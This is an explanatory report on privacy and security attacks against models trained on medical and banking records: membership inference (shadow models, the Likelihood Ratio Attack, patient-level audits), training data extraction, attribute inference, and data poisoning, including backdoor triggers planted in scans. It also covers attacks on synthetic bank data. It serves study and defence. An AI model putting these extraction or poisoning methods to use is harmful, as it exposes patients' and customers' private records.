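# Security and privacy attacks on models trained with user data, and their consequences in finance and healthcare

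## How a trained model can reveal its data or be corrupted by it

Hospitals, banks and insurers train machine learning models on personal records such as scans, clinical notes, card payments and loan histories. A trained model is a file of numbers in which nobody can look up a patient, but it can still reveal personal information. By studying its outputs, an outsider can sometimes work out whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference), get the model to output text or values from the training records (training data extraction), or infer an undisclosed fact about a person (model inversion). In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training records to change how the trained model behaves.

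Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who attacked models they had trained themselves. It shows what an attacker could do under stated conditions, but rarely what attackers have done to systems in use.

### How training fits a model to records

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge. Each training record pairs facts about a past patient (age, diagnoses, length of stay) with the known outcome, called the label. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, often millions of them. For each record, the training program feeds in the facts, finds the probability that the formula gives to the correct outcome, and computes an error score called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the true outcome gets a probability of 0.55, the loss is about 0.60; at 0.95, it is about 0.05. The program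 then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over a small batch of records and moves to the next batch. It usually runs through the whole collection many times.

The hospital wants a low error on future patients. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) explains that it cannot compute this error because it does not know the true distribution of the data, so it minimises the error on the records it has. Lowering one error usually lowers the other. But training can also lower the error on those records by fitting the model's parameters to their individual quirks, which makes the model more accurate on its training data than on other data. This is called overfitting. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used a Google cloud service to train a model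 to sort shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. It was right for 99.9% of the training records and 66% of other shoppers' records. An overfitted model also tends to give its answers a higher probability, or confidence, on training records, and an outsider can measure that difference.

### Why rare and repeated records stick

A model memorises when it retains details of particular training records, beyond general patterns. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a precise test for the simplest case, a memorised label. Over many training runs, the test compares how often the model gets a record's label right when trained with that record and when trained without it. If the difference is large (Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible cut-off), the model has memorised the label.

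Feldman argues that accurate models often have to memorize individual examples. Suppose a hospital's data include one patient with an unusual presentation, and nothing in the other records helps to predict the diagnosis. That patient may be a fluke, or may belong to a small group whose members will appear again in new data. No algorithm can tell which from a single example. Data tend to contain many such small groups, so an algorithm that ignores all the one-off cases loses accuracy. In a numerical example with 50,000 samples, about 17% of them one-offs, failing to fit these cases raised the error by about seven percentage points, where the best achievable error was about 15%. The argument concerns labels, and it does not show that a whole record will leak. It suggests that unusual patients are most at risk, and that the risk arises partly because the model needs to fit their cases to be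 accurate.

A model can also memorize data that are useless for its task. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a small language model to predict each character from the preceding ones. They stopped training when the model's error on unseen text was lowest, before overfitting in the usual sense set in. Given the sentence's opening words and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number, although it was much too small to hold the whole text. The usual remedies for overfitting did not prevent this. Only differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of training, removed the effect. The test favored the attacker, who knew the wording around the number.

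Repeated text in the training data is the best-corroborated cause of extractable memorisation in language models, according to *FictionalQA* (2025). *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment in which models trained on text containing duplicates produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on the same text with duplicates removed. It also reports that larger models memorise more. Models trained on data from the small patient groups common in hospital research also often show high memorisation, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026).

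### Four attacks

How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and see only the outputs, which may be a full list of probabilities or just the top answer. With white-box access, the attacker can also see the model's internal parameters. A bank that runs its model behind a website gives outsiders black-box access at most, while a hospital that puts its model online for other hospitals to download gives everyone white-box access.

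In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was used to train a model. The attacker usually needs all or most of the record and some similar data for comparison, but black-box access to the model is often enough. Since the attacker already has the record, the harm comes from what membership implies. The MIT course lecture *Data Privacy and Security* gives the example of a model trained only on patients with HIV, where finding a person in the training data reveals the infection. For a bank, the equivalent would be a model trained only on customers who had defaulted, whereas membership in the training data for a model of all of a large bank's customers would reveal little more than where someone banks.

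In training data extraction, the attacker tries to recover the contents of records from a generative model, one that produces text or other data, and may start with none of those records. The attacker generates many outputs, then uses a membership test to separate memorised passages from text the model made up. Black-box access can be enough, and knowing how a record is likely to begin helps a great deal. A curious user of a hospital's note-writing assistant might type a patient's name and the words "was admitted with" and get a real diagnosis back, if de-identification, the removal of names and other listed identifiers, had missed the name. A user of a bank's chat assistant might try "my account number is" to get a customer's account number.

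Model inversion means inferring an unknown attribute of a person from a model's output and other facts about that person. Suppose an attacker knows a patient's age and sex and has seen a hospital model's estimate of the patient's surgical risk, but does not know whether the patient has diabetes. The attacker runs the model once with diabetes filled in and once without, then picks the answer that better matches the estimate, allowing for how common diabetes is. The same procedure could point to a customer's income if used on a bank's model for setting overdraft limits. Besides the known facts and the output, the attacker needs only black-box access to the model. Shokri and colleagues object to calling every such inference a privacy breach by the model. They argue that an inference based on a real correlation in the population works just as well on people outside the training data, and that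 no accurate model could prevent it. Many researchers use the term "attribute inference", and some reserve "model inversion" for reconstructing a typical example of a class, such as an average face.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training records to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker needs a way to get records into the training set and some idea of how the developers collect and label them, but does not need to see the model. Someone who can write to a hospital's image archive might label scans of tumours as healthy, so that the model misses more tumours. If the attacker also puts a small mark on the mislabelled scans, the model may perform normally until it receives a scan with that mark, and then miss the tumour. This is called a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. At a bank, a fraud ring might make months of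 small, undisputed payments in an odd pattern so that the fraud detector learns to treat the pattern as harmless. If several banks use federated learning, in which they jointly train a model by sharing updates to it without sharing their records, a dishonest participant can also tamper with the updates.

Of the four attacks, only poisoning has been documented outside the laboratory, though not in medicine or finance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), considers it hard to carry out in practice but lists three cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016; mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept updating based on whatever outsiders sent them.

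### From pooled DNA to shadow models

Membership inference began in genetics. Studies that search for the genetic causes of a disease compare people with and without it at hundreds of thousands of positions where human DNA commonly varies. Researchers used to publish the frequency of each variant in each group because they assumed that no individual could be identified from an average over many people.

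Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it does not. Their method takes a person's DNA profile and asks, at each position, whether the person is closer to the group or to a reference population of similar ancestry:

D = |person − reference| − |person − group|

If a variant has a frequency of 50% in the reference population and 50.2% in the group, and both of the person's copies carry it (100%), then D is 0.50 − 0.498, or 0.002. One such difference means nothing, but over many positions the differences should average about zero if the person is not in the group and slightly above zero if the person is. With hundreds of thousands of positions, a standard statistical test can detect this. The team tried the method on laboratory mixtures of DNA, some with more than 200 contributors. In every mixture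 of more than 40 people, it identified all the individuals they were looking for, with no false positives, even where each had supplied well under 1% of the DNA.

In response, the US National Institutes of Health removed such summaries from its public databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper's publication date, and began to require researchers to apply for them. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston withdrew theirs too. NIH (2008) pointed out in a fact sheet that an attacker would first need a detailed DNA profile of the person, with at least 10,000 positions, and said it knew of no misuse. After public consultation in 2017, NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* favoured open access again, with extra protection for sensitive studies such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised traits. NIH still knew of no case outside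 research in which anyone had matched a person to a study this way.

Shokri and colleagues carried the idea over to machine learning in 2016. A model publishes no frequencies, so they needed another way to learn what membership looks like from outside. Their answer was the shadow model, a model that the attacker trains on similar data in order to learn how the target behaves on members and non-members. The attack has four steps:

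1. The attacker collects records that resemble the target's training data and trains several shadow models on parts of them, noting which records went into which model.
2. The attacker runs each shadow model on records from its own training set and on records left out of it, and labels the outputs "in" or "out".
3. The attacker trains a further model, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of output apart.
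4. The attacker sends the person's record to the target and feeds the output to the attack model, which returns "in" or "out".

The attacker may not need real data for the first step. One attack on the shopping model used artificial records, each made by altering a record until the model classified it with enough confidence, which took about 156 queries per record. Precision, the share of "in" verdicts that were correct, fell only from 94% to 90%, but the attack found about half of the members instead of nearly all.

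Part of the test used public files on hospital stays in Texas from 2006 to 2009. The target model, built by the Google service from 10,000 stays, predicted which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. The researchers tested equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data, so guessing would have been right half the time. Overall precision was 66%, but it was above 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures. The attack was 83% accurate against a network that the researchers trained themselves on the same data, and still 73% accurate when that network returned only its top answer, without probabilities. The attack did no better than guessing on a model that predicted income from census data. That model was about equally accurate on training records and on others, and it chose between only two answers, so its output gave an attacker little information.

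### Measuring an attack

These results are averages over equal numbers of members and non-members, but real attackers seldom face an even split. If 10,000 of a city's million residents are in a training set, an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of the others as members makes 9,900 errors. Even if the attacker also found every member, about half of the people labeled as members would not be in the training set.

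Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker labels every record above a chosen threshold as a member of the training data. The true positive rate is the share of members above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members above it. Researchers can fix the false positive rate at a low value, such as 0.1%, and report the true positive rate at that value. The other common measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

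The two can differ widely. The invented numbers below describe two attacks on a model trained on data from 10,000 patients. Both attacks are tested on those patients and 10,000 others.

| | Narrow attack | Broad attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the scores | 100 members above everyone else; the rest in random order | 5,000 non-members below everyone else; the rest in random order |
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 50.5% | 75% |
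| AUROC | 0.505 | 0.75 |
| Members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% (10 false accusations) | about 110 | about 20 |
| True positive rate at that point | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The narrow attack exposes 100 patients with certainty, even though it appears worthless when measured by accuracy or AUROC. An attacker who names only those patients makes no false accusations. The broad attack is good at showing who was not in the data, but it cannot identify any member with confidence.

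The example follows an argument in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which also demonstrated the problem experimentally. The paper tested a simple attack that labels a record as a training member if its loss is below a fixed threshold. The attack was 60% accurate on an image classifier. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Some images are easy to classify and get a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

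Their own method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, corrects for this one record at a time. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, and notes the range of losses that each group gives for it. The attacker then computes how probable the target's loss would be in each group and divides one by the other:

ratio = p(loss | record in) / p(loss | record out)

A high ratio suggests membership in the training data. At low false positive rates, this attack found ten times as many members as earlier attacks. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still ranks it as the state of the art when the attacker can train enough shadow models. Keeping the training settings secret offers little protection. Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025) tested this on image classifiers in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference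 Attacks*. They chose settings that made their shadow models' outputs resemble the target's, and their attack did almost as well as one that used the true settings.

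## Diagnostic models that reveal which patients they were trained on

A diagnostic model takes a scan, a heart trace or a set of test results and returns a probability for each condition it covers. *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI* (Knolle, Menten et al., 2026) measured, for each patient separately, how well membership inference attacks could tell whether that patient's data was used to train such a model. For some patients the attacks were almost always right, even where the average across the dataset was close to chance. Researchers had previously considered these models fairly safe because the attacks did no better than guessing when averaged over all patients.

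The study appeared in *Nature* in June. It used seven large clinical datasets of medical images, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and electronic health records, according to Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026). One dataset held 21,799 electrocardiograms and another 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. The team attacked models built on established research datasets, not systems that hospitals were using. The attacks failed on a large share of the data but linked some patients to a model with nearly 100% certainty, according to the Technical University of Munich's release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026).

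Measuring an attack's success rate on one patient requires many models, because the patient is either in a given model's training data or not. An auditor trains the models, includes the patient's records in about half of them, and counts how often the attack correctly determines whether the records were included. Counting by patient matters because many patients contribute several similar records. Someone with ten chest X-rays in the training data gives the model ten chances to memorise similar images, and an audit that scores each X-ray separately may miss this effect.

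### The likelihood ratio attack, step by step

Moritz Knolle, the study's first author, described the attack to Physics World as essentially a statistical test. The attacker compares the medical model's confidence in a record with that of a model trained without it. The Likelihood Ratio Attack of Carlini and colleagues is the best-known form of this test. In detail, it has four steps:

1. The attacker gathers data like the target's and trains shadow models on random halves of it, so that about half of the models include the record in question. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in most of their tests and found little benefit beyond 64.
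2. The attacker runs the record through every shadow model and notes the confidence p, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, so the attacker converts each one to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads them out into roughly a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models trained with the record and another to the models trained without it. Each curve needs only a mean (μ) and a standard deviation (σ).
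4. The attacker sends the record to the target model, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out)

where N(φ; μ, σ) = exp(−(φ − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) is the height of a bell curve.

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker has the chest X-ray of a woman with a rare lung disease and wants to know whether a hospital trained its model on it. Shadow models trained with her X-ray typically give the correct diagnosis a probability of 95%, and their log-odds have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Those trained without it typically give 62%, and their log-odds have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The hospital's model gives 94%, or log-odds of 2.75. At that value, the curve for models trained with her X-ray has a height of 0.70 and the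 curve for those trained without it has a height of 0.032, so the hospital's output is about 22 times as probable if her X-ray was in the training data. How sure the attacker can be also depends on what share of the people under suspicion were in the training data.

For a man with a clear, healthy X-ray, shadow models assign the correct answer an average probability of 99.0% when his X-ray is in the training data and 98.9% when it isn't, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points in both cases. If the hospital's model assigns 99.1%, the likelihood ratio is 1.02, and the attacker has learned almost nothing about whether the model was trained on his X-ray. The model is more confident about his X-ray than about the woman's, so an attacker who looked only for high confidence would pick the wrong patient.

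Carlini and colleagues measured how much each part of the method adds on a dataset of small photographs, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An attack with one loss threshold for all images found none of the members. Setting a separate threshold for each image found 1.7%, and adding the conversion and the bell curves raised this to 5.6%. Also querying the target with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, like those developers often add during training, raised it to 8.4%.

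A version of the attack that needs less computation trains shadow models only without the record, so the attacker can prepare them before obtaining the data of anyone they want to test. The attacker then measures how unusual the target model's confidence would be if the record had not been in its training data. In the woman's case, only about 1.2% of models trained without her X-ray would be as confident as the hospital's. On the photographs, this version found 7.1% of members, nearly as many as the full attack.

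### What the attacker needs, and what membership reveals

Georg Kaissis, a senior author of the *Nature* study, told TUM that an attacker might reach the model through a hospital network and steal the record to test in a cyberattack. The attacker also needs computers running models based on the same type of data, though that data need not overlap with the target's. When Carlini and colleagues trained shadow models on separate images from the same source, the attack worked just as well, but it identified fewer training images when the shadow models' images came from a different source. Their method also assumes that the attacker knows the correct answer for the record, though an attacker could try each possible answer if there are only a few.

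According to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), detecting that a patient's record was in the training data is not by itself a privacy risk, especially if the records are de-identified. The attack would be far more worrying if it worked with much less information about the patient.

Membership can reveal a diagnosis when everyone in the training data has the same condition, as in the earlier example of a model trained only on patients with HIV. The attacker learns something new only if the record does not already show that condition. Ben Glocker of Imperial College London, who also co-wrote the study, gave an example to Ntumba, who wrote the college's report on the work. Suppose a model predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The developers trained it only on people with cancer, so finding someone's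 blood test in the training data suggests that the person has or had the disease, even if the test alone shows no sign of it. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) raises the same concern about models that analyse tissue samples.

Knolle also gave TUM a hypothetical example of the consequences. A former cancer patient applies for private supplementary insurance years after recovering. An attacker has discovered the patient's data in a tumour-analysis model, and the information reaches the insurer through a data broker. The insurer raises the premium, and the patient never learns why.

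### Which patients are most exposed

In the audit by Knolle and colleagues, attacks succeeded disproportionately often against underrepresented patients. This held whether the team grouped patients by disease status, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol (how the scan was taken). Knolle told Physics World that minority groups tended to be over-represented among the 1% of patients at highest risk. Which groups these are depends on the dataset. Nature Asia gives the examples of people with rare diseases and people of whichever sex is less common in the data.

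An experiment by Carlini and colleagues suggests why. They added 1,000 unusual images to a training set of 50,000. For each image, they measured how far apart the "in" and "out" curves were by dividing the distance between the means by the sum of the standard deviations. The result was close to zero for ordinary images, larger for images from a slightly different source, and much larger for images with random labels. By this measure, the woman with the rare disease scores 1.7 and the man with the healthy X-ray scores 0.06. This fits Feldman's argument that accurate models often have to memorise one-off cases. A hospital record with a wrong diagnosis would presumably stand out too.

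The number of patients on whom attacks were highly successful also rose substantially with the model's capacity, roughly the amount of detail it can store. Carlini and colleagues had found that larger image classifiers were easier to attack, and that more accurate ones clearly tended to be easier to attack too. A hospital that picks the most accurate model available may therefore expose more of its patients.

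Daniel Rückert, who led the Munich team, told TUM that some medical models are also less accurate for minority patients. These patients may take a larger risk by contributing data and still get a worse diagnosis. If they withhold their records, as Knolle fears, the next training set will contain even fewer people like them.

### Is it a realistic threat?

Three months before the *Nature* paper, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argued that the danger is mostly an artefact of how researchers test. They set out five conditions, all of which must hold for an attack to be a genuine threat:

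- **Sensitive disclosure.** The training data must cover a whole population, and records that match what the attacker knows must not differ in the secret the attacker is after. It must also be plausible that the attacker knows that much.
- **No overfitting.** The target's accuracy on its training data may exceed its accuracy on new data by at most ten percentage points.
- **A competitive model.** The target's accuracy must be within 5% of the best known result for the task, since nobody would deploy a much worse model.
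- **Reliability.** At least 95% of the people whom the attack names must be real members, even when only 10% of those tested are.
- **Affordable cost.** The attack must cost less computation than training the target did.

They then checked 13 well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information used a target model that was not overfitted, and only 12 of 50 used a competitive one. The attack was reliable in 16 of the 61. Eight of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation, including the Likelihood Ratio Attack, which uses dozens or hundreds of shadow models. No combination met all of these four conditions, and the two that came closest used images of handwritten digits.

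Their argument about disclosure, which they call the membership paradox, would apply no matter how good the attacks became. If a training set covers only part of a population, people can plausibly deny being in it, because someone else might match what the attacker knows. If it covers everyone, their membership is already known.

The paradox is convincing when the attacker knows only someone's age, sex and postcode. It is much weaker when the attacker has the person's scan or heart trace, since hardly anyone else could have produced the same one. If that record turns up in the training data of a model built only from cancer patients, the patient cannot plausibly claim that it belongs to someone else. Jebreel and colleagues argue that assuming such detailed knowledge makes an attack contrived. An attacker with a full medical file does have little use for the model, but one with only a batch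 of routine blood tests could learn something new from it.

The conditions on overfitting and accuracy have a different weakness because they describe the model's average behaviour, and the *Nature* audit found that averages can hide the patients most at risk. Carlini and colleagues had already found pairs of models with identical gaps between training and test accuracy, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. A hospital could meet both conditions and still train a model that reveals that a few unusual patients were in its training data.

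The evidence on reliability is mixed. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) tested the Likelihood Ratio Attack on models trained to avoid overfitting, with members making up 10% or less of the candidates. The attack's precision, otherwise near perfect, often fell substantially. The records it flagged at the strictest thresholds also varied considerably between training runs, though the ranking of records by risk was more stable. These results support Jebreel and colleagues for most records, but they are hard to apply to patients whom an attack identifies almost every time. An attacker can even tell who these patients are likely to be, because their "in" and "out" curves lie far apart in the attacker's own shadow models.

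Cost is probably the weakest objection for medical models, many of which are small. In later work, Knolle's group trained 200 models on a collection of more than ten million electrocardiograms, which took 1,069 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Renting the processor at $2 an hour would cost a little over $2,000. That is far more than the cost of training one model, so the attack fails the condition as written, but a criminal group or a data broker could afford it.

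Jebreel and colleagues are right that an outsider cannot easily run this attack, and their survey is a good reason to distrust headline accuracy figures. But only three of the 16 datasets they reviewed were medical. They advise developers to omit privacy protection unless the data meet the survey's disclosure conditions, because even a 1% drop in performance can do harm in healthcare. The patient-level results make that advice hard to accept for a model trained on a small group of patients with one disease.

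### A harm that needs no attacker

Memorisation can also affect patients when nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a patient whose old records helped train a model returns for a new test. A person's scans and heart traces look alike over the years, so a new record may resemble the memorised one closely enough to shift the prediction towards the old diagnosis.

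The team used four datasets of electrocardiograms, chest radiographs and emergency-department records. They kept each returning patient's later records out of training, then trained 200 models per dataset, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. For each patient, 100 models had trained on that person's earlier records and 100 had not, and a statistical test compared the two groups' predictions on the later records. As a check, the team also divided the models at random, and the test found no differences.

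When the models were divided by patient history, differences appeared in every dataset. Most were small, but for some records the average predicted probability of a condition moved by more than 70 percentage points. The share of records affected depended heavily on the type of model. On the emergency records, the predictions of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees, common in clinical prediction) changed significantly for 2.25% of later records, compared with 0.12% for a neural network and 0.04% for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. The random forest's predictions also shifted for 94% of the records it had trained on. All three models had almost the same AUROC on new patients, between 0.825 and 0.834, so a hospital could have chosen logistic regression with little loss of accuracy.

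The effect became weaker and rarer with time but did not always disappear. In the largest dataset, with electrocardiograms from 1.8 million patients, there were still significant changes on records made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

When a patient returned with a condition that was absent from their earlier records, models trained on those records missed it more often than models trained without them. The paper gives the example of a patient called Alice, who has three normal heart traces in the training data and returns with a heart attack. The model gives the heart attack a much lower probability than it would if it had not been trained on her traces. If a patient's health had not changed, training on their earlier records made the model look more accurate than it was.

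The number of missed diagnoses in this experiment was modest. The experiment shows that the error exists and in which direction, but not how often it would occur in practice. The team deliberately split the records so that new conditions would be common among the later ones. They also measured accuracy only on records where they had already detected a memorisation effect, and no doctor reviewed the model's output.

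Memorisation is an obvious concern in screening programmes, because the same people return every few years and their earlier results are mostly healthy. A model that has memorised those results could repeat them after a patient develops a disease. Germany's national breast cancer programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens. A clinical trial could easily miss the problem, because most people return unchanged and memorisation improves the model's apparent accuracy for them. Trials would have to analyse patients with new conditions separately to detect it.

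De-identification makes the problem harder to fix, because a clinic cannot switch the model off for people who contributed data if nobody can easily tell who they are. A list of contributors would itself reveal membership. Knolle and colleagues suggest that developers could use membership inference attacks to find the patients whose records a model has memorised, though any patient the attack missed would remain unprotected. They also tested differential privacy, which nearly eliminated the effect when they applied it to whole patients and not just to single records.

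### Auditing models patient by patient

The *Nature* study recommends that developers assess the risk to individual patients before they release a model. Even a separate score for every record can mislead, depending on how the auditor computes it. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco et al., 2024) points out that auditors usually score a record by placing it in many randomly drawn datasets. This gives the average risk over datasets that the hospital did not use, which can differ from the risk in the hospital's own data because a patient may be unusual in one hospital's data and ordinary in another's.

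The alternative method keeps the hospital's actual dataset, swaps only the record being tested in and out, and retrains the model from different random starting points. The usual method wrongly rated 40% of the high-risk records as low-risk for an image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures, and missed 94% of the high-risk records for a program that generates artificial census records. The alternative needs a new set of models for every record it tests, which would take a great deal of computation for a large hospital.

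Most hospitals also lack staff who can program such tests. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, from July 2026, examined whether AI agents could do it instead. Each agent received a trained clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions for four security tests, including membership inference. The instructions outlined each attack but contained no working code, and the agent could use at most 40 commands to write the programs, run them and file a report. The clinical models predicted either whether a breast tumour was malignant or whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital.

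Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, at a total cost of about $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 11 of 18 for $27, and most of its failures came from stopping before it had written the report. Claude took about 25 minutes to audit all six clinical models once, which the paper compares with weeks for a manual audit.

The agents followed their instructions, but the instructions specified the wrong measurement. The membership test trained four shadow models, tried the attack on up to 200 members and as many non-members, and scored the target model by the attack's average accuracy. All six clinical models scored between 0.965 and 1.000 out of 1, so the attack was right less than 52% of the time. A model could get the same score even if the attack identified a few of its training patients with certainty.

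Better instructions would require a result for each patient and group, with special attention to the 1% at highest risk. The programming should not be much harder, since Carlini and colleagues' outline of their attack is only 15 lines long and their code is public. But the agents in this test worked only with small, simple models and did not have to decide which attacks to run. A patient-level audit of an imaging model would also require training hundreds of copies of the model, so computing time would cost far more than the agent.

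## Synthetic bank transactions and the real records behind them

Synthetic data are artificial records produced by a model trained on real ones. Banks and hospitals want them because privacy laws and internal rules make real records hard to share. With a good synthetic copy, a bank could let an outside firm develop a fraud detector, or a hospital could give researchers data to analyse, without sharing the real records. According to *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026), JPMorgan has called synthetic data a potential solution to privacy problems in finance, and the US Department of Health and Human Services sees them as a way to make health data more accessible.

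Synthetic bank transactions can reveal whose records the model was trained on, even though no synthetic row belongs to a real person. The MIDST challenge, a contest that Canada's Vector Institute ran in 2024 and 2025, measured how well membership inference attacks work on such data. The best attack that used only the synthetic rows found 25% of the real training records while wrongly flagging 10% of other records. With access to the model as well, the best attack found 46%.

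### How a diffusion model produces a row

The contest used diffusion models, a type first developed for images that now produces some of the most realistic synthetic tables. They work in three steps:

1. The training program takes a real row x₀, with its values scaled to a common range, and mixes it with random noise ε. The noise level t sets the proportions: x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε. At low levels α_t is close to 1 and the row is almost intact. At the highest levels α_t is close to 0 and almost nothing of the row remains.
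2. The model receives the noisy row and the noise level, and estimates the noise. The loss is the squared distance between this estimate and the true noise, and training lowers it over many rows and noise levels.
3. To generate a new row, the program starts from pure noise and uses the model to remove a little at a time, in some models over 2,000 steps, until a realistic row remains.

Suppose a payment has a scaled amount of 1.2, the noise is −0.5 and α_t is 0.9. The model receives 0.98. If it estimates the noise at −0.4, the loss for that column is 0.01, and if it estimates −0.1, the loss is 0.16. A model that has memorised the payment can estimate the noise more accurately, because the noise can be calculated from the original amount. For columns that hold categories, such as payment type, some models randomly change or blank out entries instead of adding noise.

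### The MIDST challenge

The organisers used the Berka dataset, real records that a Czech bank released around 1999. It covers about 5,300 clients and a million transactions, with linked tables on accounts, loans and credit cards. They trained each model on 20,000 sampled transactions and gave contestants a set of rows for it, half of which came from its training data. Contestants had to score each row from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be one of the training rows. To help them develop their attacks, the organisers also supplied 30 shadow models of each type and revealed which rows they were trained on.

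The contest had four tracks, one for each combination of access level and training data. In the white-box tracks, contestants had both the model and its synthetic rows. In the black-box tracks, they had only the synthetic rows. The model was trained either on the transactions table alone or on the linked tables as well. Entries were scored by their true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, so random guessing would score 10%. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 71 participants made more than 700 submissions.

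| Track | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% |
| White-box, linked tables | 35% | none clearly better than guessing |
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% |
| Black-box, linked tables | 23% | 20% |

One team, from Carnegie Mellon University, won all four tracks.

The single-table scores are for the easier of two targets. Contestants could attack either TabDDPM, which adds noise directly to the row, or TabSyn, which first compresses the row into a code and adds noise to that. Only the better score counted, and the few teams that tried both did better on TabDDPM. *FERMI* (Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same kind of white-box attack on both models and found 38.8% of TabDDPM's members and 13.6% of TabSyn's. Compression may protect the records, or researchers may not yet have found the right attack on TabSyn.

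### How the winning attack used noise

The Carnegie Mellon team first tried SecMI, a strong attack on image generators, but on tables it did little better than guessing. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) report in *Winning the MIDST Challenge* that a much simpler method worked better. They added one fixed sample of noise to the row they wanted to test, gave the result to the model and took a low loss as a sign that the row was a member of the training data. At the best noise level, this found 24.7% of TabDDPM's members.

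The result depended heavily on which random noise the team used. Picking the best of 1,000 noise samples for each model raised the figure to 36.3%, but an attacker could not know in advance which sample that was. So the team measured each row's loss with 300 noise samples at each of seven noise levels, which gave 2,100 numbers per row. They then trained a small neural network on rows from the shadow models to tell members from non-members by their pattern of losses. In the team's own tests, the network identified 44.8% of members.

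All seven noise levels were low, between steps 5 and 100. At step 1,000 the simple method found 10.2% of members, the same as guessing, presumably because the noise left too little of the row for memorisation to help.

An attacker with black-box access cannot measure the original model's loss, so the team trained a new diffusion model on the synthetic rows and measured its losses instead. This works only if the synthetic rows retain traces of the real records, which explains why the scores were lower.

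German, Samira and colleagues (2025), in *MIA-EPT*, looked for the same traces without building a new diffusion model for each target. They trained simple models on the synthetic rows to predict each column from the others. They then hid each value of a real row in turn and checked how well the models predicted it. If the predictions were unusually good, the row was more likely to be a member. The attack took second place in the black-box track with linked tables.

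### Why the usual check misses such leaks

Companies that sell or release synthetic data often check its privacy with a measure called distance to the closest record. For each synthetic row, they find the most similar training row and measure the distance between the two. They do the same for real rows held out of training. The synthetic data pass if the closest synthetic rows are no closer to the training data than the closest held-out rows are, usually judged by the 5th percentile of each set of distances.

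This test catches a model that copies its training data, but it misses subtler leaks. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) trained 20 diffusion models on the Czech transactions, and the synthetic data from all 20 passed it. They then ran the winning MIDST attack on each model, with 200 members and 200 non-members. In most cases, the attack found more than 5% of members with no false positives using black-box access, and it usually found more than 20% with white-box access.

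In a different dataset, a sample of US census records, one leak came from a person's country of birth, the Netherlands. When an older type of generator trained on that person's record, 92% of its synthetic datasets contained someone born in the Netherlands, compared with none when it trained without the record. Anyone who knew that this was the only person born there who could be in the training data could check for membership by searching the synthetic data for "Netherlands". The distance check missed this because it gave all the columns equal weight, and the synthetic people born in the Netherlands differed from the real one in so many other ways that they were not the closest rows. A bank could have the same problem with the only customer who receives payments from a particular country.

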